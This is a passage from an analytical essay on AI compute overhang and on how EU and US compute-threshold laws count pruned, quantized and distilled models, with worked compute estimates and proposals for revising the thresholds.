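Takeoff requires a fixed total to start, so slower progress in one pool means the others must contribute more first. A pause in software research therefore delays takeoff until investment and hardware make up the difference, and leaves more software gains for AI researchers to find once takeoff begins.

They would also find them faster. In the model, a hundredfold increase in investment pays for an AI model ten times larger and ten times as many copies of it. Ten times as many copies do about 3.2 (√10) times as much research.

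The published results are for a related case, in which developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff. The maximum speed rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. Without extra copies, it rises only from 25.5 to 28. Several of the parameters are arbitrary and the post presents its numbers as illustrations, but comparing the two results shows that the extra copies cause most of the increase.

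The model assumes that a software gain is worth the same at any scale. Suppose a pause leaves nine orders of magnitude of software gains at the start of takeoff instead of seven, and investment is 100 times higher by then. The software part of the speed is 9/7 × 3.2 ≈ 4.1 times what it would have been without the pause. The factor falls to 8/7 × 3.2 ≈ 3.6 if only one of the two extra orders carries over to larger models, and to 3.2 if neither does. Partial carry-over reduces the speedup only a little because most of the speedup comes from having the hardware to run more researchers.

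In this model, a cap on training compute has nearly the opposite effect of a pause in software research. If a cap holds down investment, software has to supply more of the total before takeoff, so less software progress is left for afterward. The danger would be a cap that ended suddenly, which the model doesn't cover. A commenter also pointed out that the investment pool isn't fixed. Worldwide spending on AI chips keeps growing, so a developer that holds back can make a bigger jump later.

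### How much faster is the catch-up?

Gan's model does cover hardware that builds up during a pause. It follows a company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top experts at almost everything, which normally takes 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, and research speed grows with the square root of compute. If the company stops for δ months, starting in month z, a milestone that it would have reached at t₀ arrives instead at t, where

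e^(γt) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γz) × (e^(γδ) − 1)

and γ is half the growth rate of compute, or about 0.058 a month. For a 12-month pause at the very start, the last term equals 1. The final milestone has e^(γ × 18) ≈ 2.83, so the pause raises the total to 3.83, which corresponds to month 23.2. The company finishes about five months late instead of twelve, and covers the whole distance in 11 months instead of 18.

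In the model, this catch-up makes the company safer. Each month of operating a powerful system adds risk, and so does each step forward, however fast the company takes it. Moving faster reduces the time spent operating the most dangerous systems. An early 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety in the meantime. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance, because the company operates a more dangerous system while it waits.

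This result depends heavily on the assumption about steps. People who worry about overhang usually believe that a step becomes more dangerous when the company takes it faster. If they are right, catching up could add risk. The 75% is also a judgment, which Gan takes from the AI Futures Project.

### Precedents in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies. The aim was to find steady growth, then a halt with an outside cause, then rapid growth back to the old trend. Nothing matched fully. These came closest:

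| Technology | Interruption | What followed | Why it doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land speed records | Second World War | Little progress until 1963, then two very fast years with jet engines | Growth fell short of the old trend and didn't last |
| Optical cables | The next design needed three changes at once | Rapid growth back to the trend | The cause was technical |
| Particle accelerators | Old designs reached their limits | Rapid growth with new designs | The cause was technical |
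| Alcohol in the US | Prohibition, 1920–1933 | People drank less than before the ban | No sign of a sudden fall in cost, though the cost data are missing |

In the LessWrong discussion of *are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a commenter proposed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited battleships until 1936, as an example. By the commenter's weighted count, the US expanded its carrier fleet about eightfold during the Second World War, using aircraft that had improved throughout the treaty years. The post's author checked the tonnage figures and found that some were off by a factor of 10. Another commenter thought the war was enough to explain the building program.

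AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Investors and skilled people also leave a field they expect to stay restricted. And if the banned technology was a main source of demand for its key input, that input improves more slowly.

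One reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection, and the land speed records partly support it, because jet engines improved for aircraft while nobody was breaking records. Whether AI chips would improve similarly depends on the policy. A ban on most uses of AI would shrink the market for chips, while Larsen and Dean's cap would keep demand high because companies would use them to serve customers.

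### Chinese developers under export controls

US export controls have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, so Chinese developers offer a partial test of the effects of scarce compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. The table uses models from earlier sections.

| Method | Chinese example | Saving | Developers outside China |
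|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 takes up 1.5 TB instead of 5.6 TB | OpenAI released 4-bit models in 2025, before either of these |
| Mixture of experts | The smaller DeepSeek-V4 model | Each token uses 13 billion of 284 billion parameters | NVIDIA and Google use it too |
| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1's 32-billion-parameter student | 21 times fewer parameters than its teacher, for 72.6% instead of 79.8% on AIME | NVIDIA and Mistral build smaller models this way |

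None of these methods needed scarcity. In the case of 4-bit weights, a company with access to the best chips got there first.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer with one-ninth of its rival's compute should be two years behind. But the AI Futures Project estimates the American lead over China at only four to eight months. Taken at face value, this would mean that Chinese developers get much more out of each chip than American developers do.

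But much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, so this borrowing may make the gap look four to eight months shorter than it is. Total compute is also a poor guide to the size of the largest training runs, because companies use much of it to serve customers.

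The two groups' circumstances differ less than the comparison requires. American developers were also short of chips in 2026. The controls have changed too, and Forethought writes that NVIDIA successfully lobbied the US government to remove them from its chips.

It is also hard to tell who invented what. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 methods that Barnett traced for DeepSeek-V3, and that share is probably too high, since developers tend to cite their own work. The leading American companies publish much less, so they may have used some of the same methods earlier without telling anyone.

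Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in China, because the country already has enough chips for most of the experiments involved. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* predicts that the controls will slow AI progress without preventing it. These views are compatible, since a country can keep inventing methods and still lack the chips to use them fully.

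A better test of unused efficiency would come if Chinese developers suddenly had as many chips as American ones. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, a training run with nine times the compute lowers loss by about 10% without new methods. Only a larger drop than that would suggest that scarcity had let unused efficiency build up.

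## How do current laws count pruned, quantized and distilled models?

Laws with compute thresholds generally count the compute that went into a model's weights. A pruned or quantized model keeps the original's count because it keeps weights that the original training produced. A distilled model that starts from new weights has its own count, which usually leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Two models of the same size and ability can therefore fall on opposite sides of a threshold, depending on how their developers made them. New York passed a clause on distilled models in December 2025 but removed it in March 2026, before the law took effect.

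### The EU's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which are models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A provider is usually the company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts training compute. The Commission will base its enforcement on these guidelines, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

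| Training compute | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, images or video | Normally a general-purpose model | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content |
| Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk | The duties above, plus notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting it from cyberattacks |

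Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk.

A model's status depends on more than compute. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones, but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A pruned model that has lost most of its ability could therefore leave the stricter category, and an unusually strong distilled model could enter it.

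The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

### What the Commission counts

For the 10²⁵ threshold, a provider should in general count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then list particular cases:

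| Use of compute | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's own weights | Yes |
| Earlier training of weights taken from another model | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
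| Evaluations, and experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. But if the developer makes the data public, the Commission counts none of that compute, because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the weights, so generating data makes no difference.

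Every operation counts equally at any precision. Training at 4 bits therefore lowers the cost of a training run without lowering its legal count. This leaves room for mistakes, because a provider may estimate compute from its hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilization

If a developer trained a model at 4 bits on NVIDIA's GB300 but calculated the training compute using the chip's peak 16-bit throughput and the same utilization, they would report a sixth of the true figure. The Commission allows an error of up to 30%.

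Sparse training raises a similar problem, because the guidelines' annex on training compute has no rule for counting multiplications by zero. At 50% sparsity, two careful estimates of the same run on an ordinary chip could differ by a factor of about two, depending on whether they count these multiplications.

### When is a compressed model a new model?

Paragraph 23 of the guidelines treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission takes this broad view because techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging weights make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If a company rounds its own model's weights to 4 bits, it is legally still the same model, with the same compute and duties.

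Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the guidelines apply that deadline to a model's entire lifecycle. A company that released a model in early 2025 and a pruned version in 2026 could argue that the 2027 deadline also covers the pruned version.

Distillation is harder to classify. Paragraph 122 lets a provider leave out the compute used to train a teacher, which the guidelines call the parent model, "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". If a company's student counts as the same model as its teacher, as paragraph 23 seems to imply, its total already includes the teacher's compute, and the exemption changes little. If the student is a separate model, the exemption leaves out most of the compute used to produce it.

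The law firm DLA Piper takes the first view. In *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it reads the guidelines as counting the original model's compute for distilled and quantized variants. On this reading, paragraph 122 mainly prevents double counting, for example when a developer trains a model on the outputs of its own earlier version.

But the Commission also defines a lifecycle as beginning with the large pretraining run that builds a model's general capabilities. A student that starts from random weights and trains on trillions of tokens has such a run of its own, so it arguably begins a new lifecycle. This reading seems better for such students, because otherwise the exemption, whose wording covers teachers in general, would have almost no effect when a company distills its own model.

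When a student begins as a pruned copy of its teacher, as NVIDIA's Minitron models do, the provider has to count the teacher's training because the student inherited the teacher's weights. The exemption only means that the provider doesn't count that training twice, so the two paragraphs don't conflict in this case.

### When another company compresses the model

Different rules apply if a company modifies someone else's model. The Commission treats the company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

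If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model. A company that exceeds the limit with a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties itself. Its documentation and training summary need to cover only the modification.

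The Commission expects few modifications at present to reach a third of the original model's training compute. Compression rarely comes close, since post-training quantization and one-shot pruning involve no training, and repairing the pruned models described earlier took at most a few percent.

Compute is also a poor measure of how much compression changes a model. In Lasby and colleagues' tests, deleting half of a model's experts without retraining removed much of its general ability but little of its coding ability. The one-third rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still apply its underlying test to such a case, but it is less likely to worry about a loss of ability than a gain.

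DeepSeek's R1 students started from Qwen and Llama models, so their cumulative compute includes the pretraining of those models but not the training of R1. Under the one-third rule, a company that trained similar students today would become their provider only if the distillation used more than a third of the compute used for the Qwen or Llama model. Distillation on 800,000 examples would use far less.

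### One teacher and two smaller models

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model that processes each token with 100 billion parameters. The company then makes two smaller models from it.

To make a pruned model, the company deletes half the neurons in every layer, leaving about 50 billion active parameters. It repairs the damage with 100 billion tokens of distillation from the original:

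- training the pruned model: 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹¹ = 3 × 10²² FLOP
- running the teacher on the same text: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 2 × 10²² FLOP

The total of 5 × 10²² FLOP is 0.025% of the original training compute.

The company also trains a student with 8 billion parameters from random weights, on 10 trillion tokens. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every token:

- training the student: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 10¹³ = 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP
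- running the teacher on the same text: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second figure may not count, because the Commission's rule on synthetic data refers to generating data, and here the teacher only scores existing text. But the teacher's forward passes contribute to the student's capabilities, so the general rule probably includes them. If it does, the student's count is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is five times its own training compute and a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold.

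| Model | Compute that matters in the EU | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 2 × 10²⁶ | All general-purpose and systemic-risk duties |
| Pruned model, made by the same company | 2 × 10²⁶, plus 5 × 10²² for the repair | The same, as part of the teacher's lifecycle |
| Pruned model, if another company makes it | 5 × 10²² for the modification, against a limit of 6.7 × 10²⁵ | No provider duties for the company that pruned it |
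| Student with new weights | 2.5 × 10²⁴, including the teacher's forward passes | Documentation, copyright policy and training summary |

The last row assumes that the student begins its own lifecycle. If the student counts as the same model as its teacher under paragraph 23, all the systemic-risk duties apply to it too.

The other company would reach the one-third limit only if it repaired the pruned model with about 130 trillion tokens of distillation. The largest such run described earlier used about 480 billion.

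The student's status could change if its training text came from the teacher. Generating a token takes about as much compute as reading one, so generating 10 trillion tokens and using all of them would again add 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating 48 trillion tokens and keeping the best 10 trillion would bring the total above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the systemic-risk presumption would apply. Publishing the data would bring the count back down to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP without changing the student.

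The way the company makes a model can affect its compute count more than the model's size does. Suppose it trained a student with 50 billion parameters, as many as the pruned model uses, from random weights on the same 10 trillion tokens. This would take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the student and 2 × 10²⁴ for the teacher, which together are half the systemic-risk threshold. The pruned model's count is 40 times that total, even if the two models perform equally well.

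### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act set a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to follow California's law more closely. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the changes.

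| | RAISE Act, December 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in compute, or a model distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the heaviest duties | Those that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue over $500 million, including affiliates |

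The amended act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, no longer contains the distillation clause. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, its compute count includes a model's original training run, so a developer can't avoid the law by pruning or quantizing a frontier model. Quantized training doesn't avoid it either, because the act counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones.

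In the example above, the teacher and the company's own pruned model are frontier models in both states, but the student is not a frontier model in either. Even with the teacher's forward passes included, its training took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a fortieth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The count would exceed the threshold only if it included the teacher's training, and the definition refers to the training of the model itself.

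It is less clear whether a company that prunes another developer's frontier model counts as a frontier developer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the definition of a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model. The pruned model qualifies as a frontier model because of its original training run, which someone else carried out. It would be hard to argue that a company that used 5 × 10²² operations has trained the model.

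California and New York both require large frontier developers to publish safety protocols. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. These duties would cover the company's teacher and pruned model but not its student.

### What New York's distillation clause would have covered

The original clause defined distillation broadly. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes it as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. This definition would have covered both student models that learn to match a teacher's probabilities and those that train on its text.

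The $5 million minimum would have excluded many of them. The European Commission's own worked estimate assumes that an H100 chip runs at 50% of its peak speed, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the costs would be:

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter student, its own training only | 270,000 | $0.8 million |
| The same student, with the teacher's forward passes | 1.4 million | $4.2 million |
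| Minitron 8B, pruned from a 15-billion-parameter model and distilled | 4,100 | $12,000 |

The student in the example would have fallen just outside the clause. Minitron 8B would also have fallen outside it, even if its parent had been a frontier model, because it would have cost only about 1/400 of the minimum.

At the same price, $5 million buys about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The clause would therefore have covered distilled models trained with between roughly 3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. The amended law leaves these models out, though they could be strong. Because the law's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million training frontier models, the clause would mainly have added distilled models from companies already covered for their larger ones. A small company that distilled a rival's model for $6 million would still have had no duties.

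### The FRONTIER Act

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would create national rules with a similar definition. It would also set the threshold at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count would include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

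The definition doesn't mention distillation, so the teacher and the pruned model in the example would be frontier models and the student would not, as in California and New York.

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Pruning doesn't obviously meet this definition, and the Commerce Department would have to write more detailed criteria. Counting it would hardly change the compute total, because retraining a pruned model adds so little to the compute used in the original training run.

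The duties would depend on a developer's size, measured over the previous 36 months:

- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year.
- For a developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, government-licensed organizations would also assess whether it was reducing those risks enough.

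A company that only distilled other developers' models could meet either financial test and still have none of these duties, as long as it never trained a model above the threshold.

The official in charge could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. The bill calls for a review at least every two years to decide whether an increase is justified. In setting the threshold, the official would have to aim to cover models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware.

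Those instructions can conflict. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of two or three a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ in two years. Covering that ability would then require lowering the threshold, which the bill doesn't allow. Distillation widens the gap between the threshold and the compute counted, because a student's count can be far lower still.

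Raising the threshold over time would keep the law focused on the leading developers. As training runs grow, more developers will pass a fixed threshold with models well behind the best ones. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the bill's target as "the handful of companies" at the leading edge, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the bill's stated standard is catastrophic risk, and a model doesn't become less dangerous because others have overtaken it.

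The FRONTIER Act has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists only one action since its introduction, a referral to two House committees on 23 July. By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared a committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

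### Has the EU threshold changed?

The Commission can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold without a new act of Parliament, and can add benchmarks or other indicators to it. There is no sign that it had done either by early December 2026.

So far, the pressure has been to update a compute threshold that dates from 2023. In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to revise it, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so.

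The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the new law postponed deadlines for high-risk AI systems, partly because technical standards were late. The high-risk rules concern uses of AI such as safety components in products, and are separate from the compute thresholds for general-purpose models.

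## How should compute thresholds allow for removable capacity?

Compute thresholds work best as a simple way to pick out models for closer inspection. Pruning and quantization barely affect them, because a compressed model keeps the training compute count of the original. Distillation and more efficient training weaken them more, since both produce capable models with low counts, and changing the threshold doesn't fully solve this. The most workable approach is probably to make the companies that train the largest models responsible for those models and every model they derive from them, and to test the strongest distilled models from other companies.

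### A filter or a measure of risk?

Regulators would like to identify a dangerous model before its release, and ideally before training starts. Training compute is useful here because a developer can easily calculate it in advance, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model's design. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute should serve only as an initial filter. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification, model evaluations and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards the model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full ecological risk assessment.

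Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute predicts risk too poorly to justify thresholds in their current form. On one public leaderboard, the best scores of models with under 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years, and small models often beat much larger ones. Two models can also have the same compute count when only one has had safety training. No government had justified setting the threshold at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations rather than some other number.

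The leaderboard evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by parameters instead of compute. Llama-3 8B, one of Hooker's small models that outperformed a much larger one, was trained on over 15 trillion tokens. By the 6ND formula, that is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a lot of compute for a small model.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. It tracks a model's loss, loss tracks ability, and ability tracks risk, but each only roughly. They argue that errors in a filter are tolerable if closer inspection follows, and that more accurate measures are harder to obtain and come too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers will probably appear in such models first.

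This reply works well for new dangers but less well for dangers that a leading model has already shown, because later developers may reproduce them with far less compute. A threshold is therefore better at finding the first model with a given ability than at finding later ones.

### Which savings weaken a threshold?

| Saving | Effect on the training count | What changes in practice |
|---|---|---|
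| Pruning or quantization after training | None, apart from small repairs | More people can afford to run the model |
| Training at lower precision | None | The same count costs less |
| More efficient training | Falls | More developers can produce the ability |
| Distillation into new weights | Falls, unless the law counts the teacher | More developers can produce and run much of the ability |

Compression after training matters mainly for rules that depend on cloud companies, which can verify customers' identities and keep records but can't see a model running on someone's own computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) therefore describes compression onto consumer hardware as moving the point at which regulators could intervene. The training compute count still identifies the original model correctly, but by then the weights may be on thousands of private machines.

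*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four general ways to keep a capable model below a threshold: training an existing model much further, reusing a trained model (including through distillation), enlarging a trained model, and using more compute at inference. It estimates that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. For distillation, this estimate is based largely on how much smaller students are than their teachers, but much smaller students can lose a lot of ability, as R1's did. Ten is therefore best read as an upper figure for a student that nearly matches its teacher.

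### How fast does a fixed number go out of date?

If training efficiency improves by a factor g each year, an ability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

after t years. The time until it takes a tenth as much is log 10 / log g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁵ | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 8.8 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2× | 3.3 | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
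| 3× | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10× | 1.0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |

Published estimates span this whole range and beyond, so it is unclear whether a threshold of 10²⁶ will stay meaningful for one year or nine. The best-supported estimate for training alone is a twofold or threefold efficiency gain each year. A distilled student that saved the full factor of ten would match 2.1 years of threefold annual progress in one step.

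The cost of reaching a given ability falls faster than the compute needed, because computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, and they cite evidence that the computing a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If efficiency also triples each year, the same ability would take 10²⁵ operations after 2.1 years and cost about $3.5 million.

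### Lower the number or raise it?

As with the FRONTIER Act, a threshold has to fall to keep covering the same ability and rise to keep covering only the leading models. Suppose a threshold starts at 10²⁶, efficiency improves threefold a year, and the largest runs keep growing fourfold a year, as they have since about 2010. After 2.1 years, the threshold would have to be 10²⁵ to cover the same ability and about 1.8 × 10²⁷ to cover only the leading models, a 180-fold difference.

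The main objection to lowering the threshold is the burden on small developers and regulators. Efficiency gains let more small companies and universities build models with a given ability, and a falling threshold would put duties on them and give regulators more models to check. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10²⁶. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore only about double the number of models covered, which seems manageable. Lowering it further to 10²⁴ could add many more.

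Heim and Koessler also point out that efficiency sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. An ability that is dangerous today may be less so in three years if defenders have used the same models to strengthen their systems. Regulators may also learn that the models they have been inspecting are harmless, which would justify raising the threshold. But a regulator who raises it only to reduce the workload is accepting more risk.

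Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the purpose of the duty it triggers. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argues more generally that a threshold should match the purpose of the policy. The threshold should rise with the largest training runs if the duty is to notify the government about models with unknown abilities, but fall with the compute needed to cause a specific known harm if the duty is to prevent that harm. One number can't serve both purposes for long, so a law with both needs two numbers or a second kind of test.

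### Counting the teacher and tracing descent

Lawmakers could stop distillation from lowering the count by adding the teacher's compute to the student's. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which proposes strict limits on advanced AI, defines training compute this way. This definition would raise the count for the 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier legal example from 2.5 × 10²⁴ to about 2 × 10²⁶, which exceeds the thresholds in Europe, California and New York.

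Pistillo and Villalobos suggest covering any student whose teacher is above the threshold, or lowering the threshold tenfold for models that reuse others. The tenfold rule would lower the European threshold to 10²⁴ and the American one to 10²⁵, and the same student would exceed only the European one.

Counting all of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total would cover too many models. Alpaca cost $600 to make, yet it would have counted as a frontier model if its teacher had been one. Requiring a minimum amount of compute for the student would exclude such projects, but a high minimum would also exclude strong students. New York's abandoned $5 million minimum would have narrowly excluded the student in the example.

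The teacher's compute is also a weak guide to what the student can do. In Bao and colleagues' tests, a half-billion-parameter student did worse with a 14-billion-parameter teacher than with a 3-billion-parameter one, so counting the teacher's compute would have given the weaker student the higher total.

Enforcement would be difficult too. A developer usually doesn't know how much compute a rival's model took, and may not know which models generated the text in a public dataset. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) notes that distillation makes it harder to see where and how a model acquired its performance. Even for ordinary training, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK have relied on developers' self-reported figures, with no independent technical way to verify them.

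Tracing weights is easier than tracing text, because a derived model begins as a copy of a particular file. Tracing them can change whether a model exceeds a threshold. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continuing the training of frontier models, gives a total of 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP for its larger model and concludes that this is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The total appears to include only the developers' own stages of training. If the model they started from took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a rule that traced weights would count that compute too and put the larger model above the threshold.

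### Revising the number on a schedule

Regularly revising a threshold keeps the simple count of compute and changes only the cutoff. How often to revise it depends on the rate of progress, which is disputed. If reviews were two years apart, the compute needed for an ability would fall between them by a factor of 1.7 at the slowest rate in the table above, 9 at a threefold annual rate and 100 at a tenfold annual rate. Heim and Koessler recommended that the US government check at least every couple of months whether its threshold needed changing.

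Regulators also need a method for choosing the new threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a set level of performance with less compute than earlier models needed. Distilled models would distort this method. If the 8-billion-parameter student reached the reference score, the threshold would drop to 2.5 × 10²⁴ for all developers, including those without a teacher, who would need far more compute to get the same score. Regulators would have to either exclude distilled models from the calculation or include the compute used to train their teachers.

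According to Ansari's hardware paper, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and reviewing it periodically. This would put fewer companies under the strictest rules, but it would also exclude even more strong distilled models than the present threshold does.

Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with a percentile. Each year, the 5% to 10% of models that rank highest on an index of several risk measures would get extra scrutiny. The EU defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60% of median income, so the line moves with incomes without anyone revising it.

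A threshold set as a percentile of models needs a rule for whether compressed copies count. Pistillo and Villalobos note that the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models at the end of 2024, including over 80,000 modified versions of Llama. If each counts as a model, the top 5% contains more than 50,000 models, and every new batch of weak variants enlarges that group and brings in models that would otherwise have ranked too low. A developer also can't know before training whether its model will rank high enough to meet the threshold, so a percentile loses one of the main advantages of counting compute.

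### Adding inference compute

A model that reasons for longer can match one with more training, so a training count alone may understate what it can do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write the same idea more generally as

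C_OOM = a log(C_tr) + b log(C_inf)

where C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights that someone has to choose. They call it "straightforward, albeit imperfect".

If a = 1 and b = 0.7, with logarithms to base 10 and inference measured as a multiple of normal use, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations scores 25 in normal use. With 30 times the normal inference compute, it scores 25 + 0.7 × log 30 ≈ 26.0, which is what a model trained with 10²⁶ operations scores in normal use.

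As Ord points out, a threshold on this score would depend on how someone uses the model as well as on the model itself. The same weights could be below the threshold for one user and above it for another, and a developer who has published them can't control which. Ord's possible fix is to add a lower training threshold, such as 10²⁴, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. This threshold would again apply to models rather than uses, though regulators would have to decide which training qualifies.

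The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute also varies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute can replace a roughly 100-fold increase in training compute. Beyond that, they estimate that most abilities stop improving, while mathematics and coding continue to gain.

A further problem with including inference compute in the formula is that pruning a model can lower its score without reducing its ability. Suppose an engineer deletes half of a model's neurons with no loss of ability, and a user generates as many tokens as before. C_inf halves, so the score falls by 0.7 × log 2 ≈ 0.21, as if the model had been trained with 38% less compute. If the user then doubled the number of tokens, the answers could improve, but the score would only return to its original value. A count of training compute alone would correctly stay the same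 after pruning.

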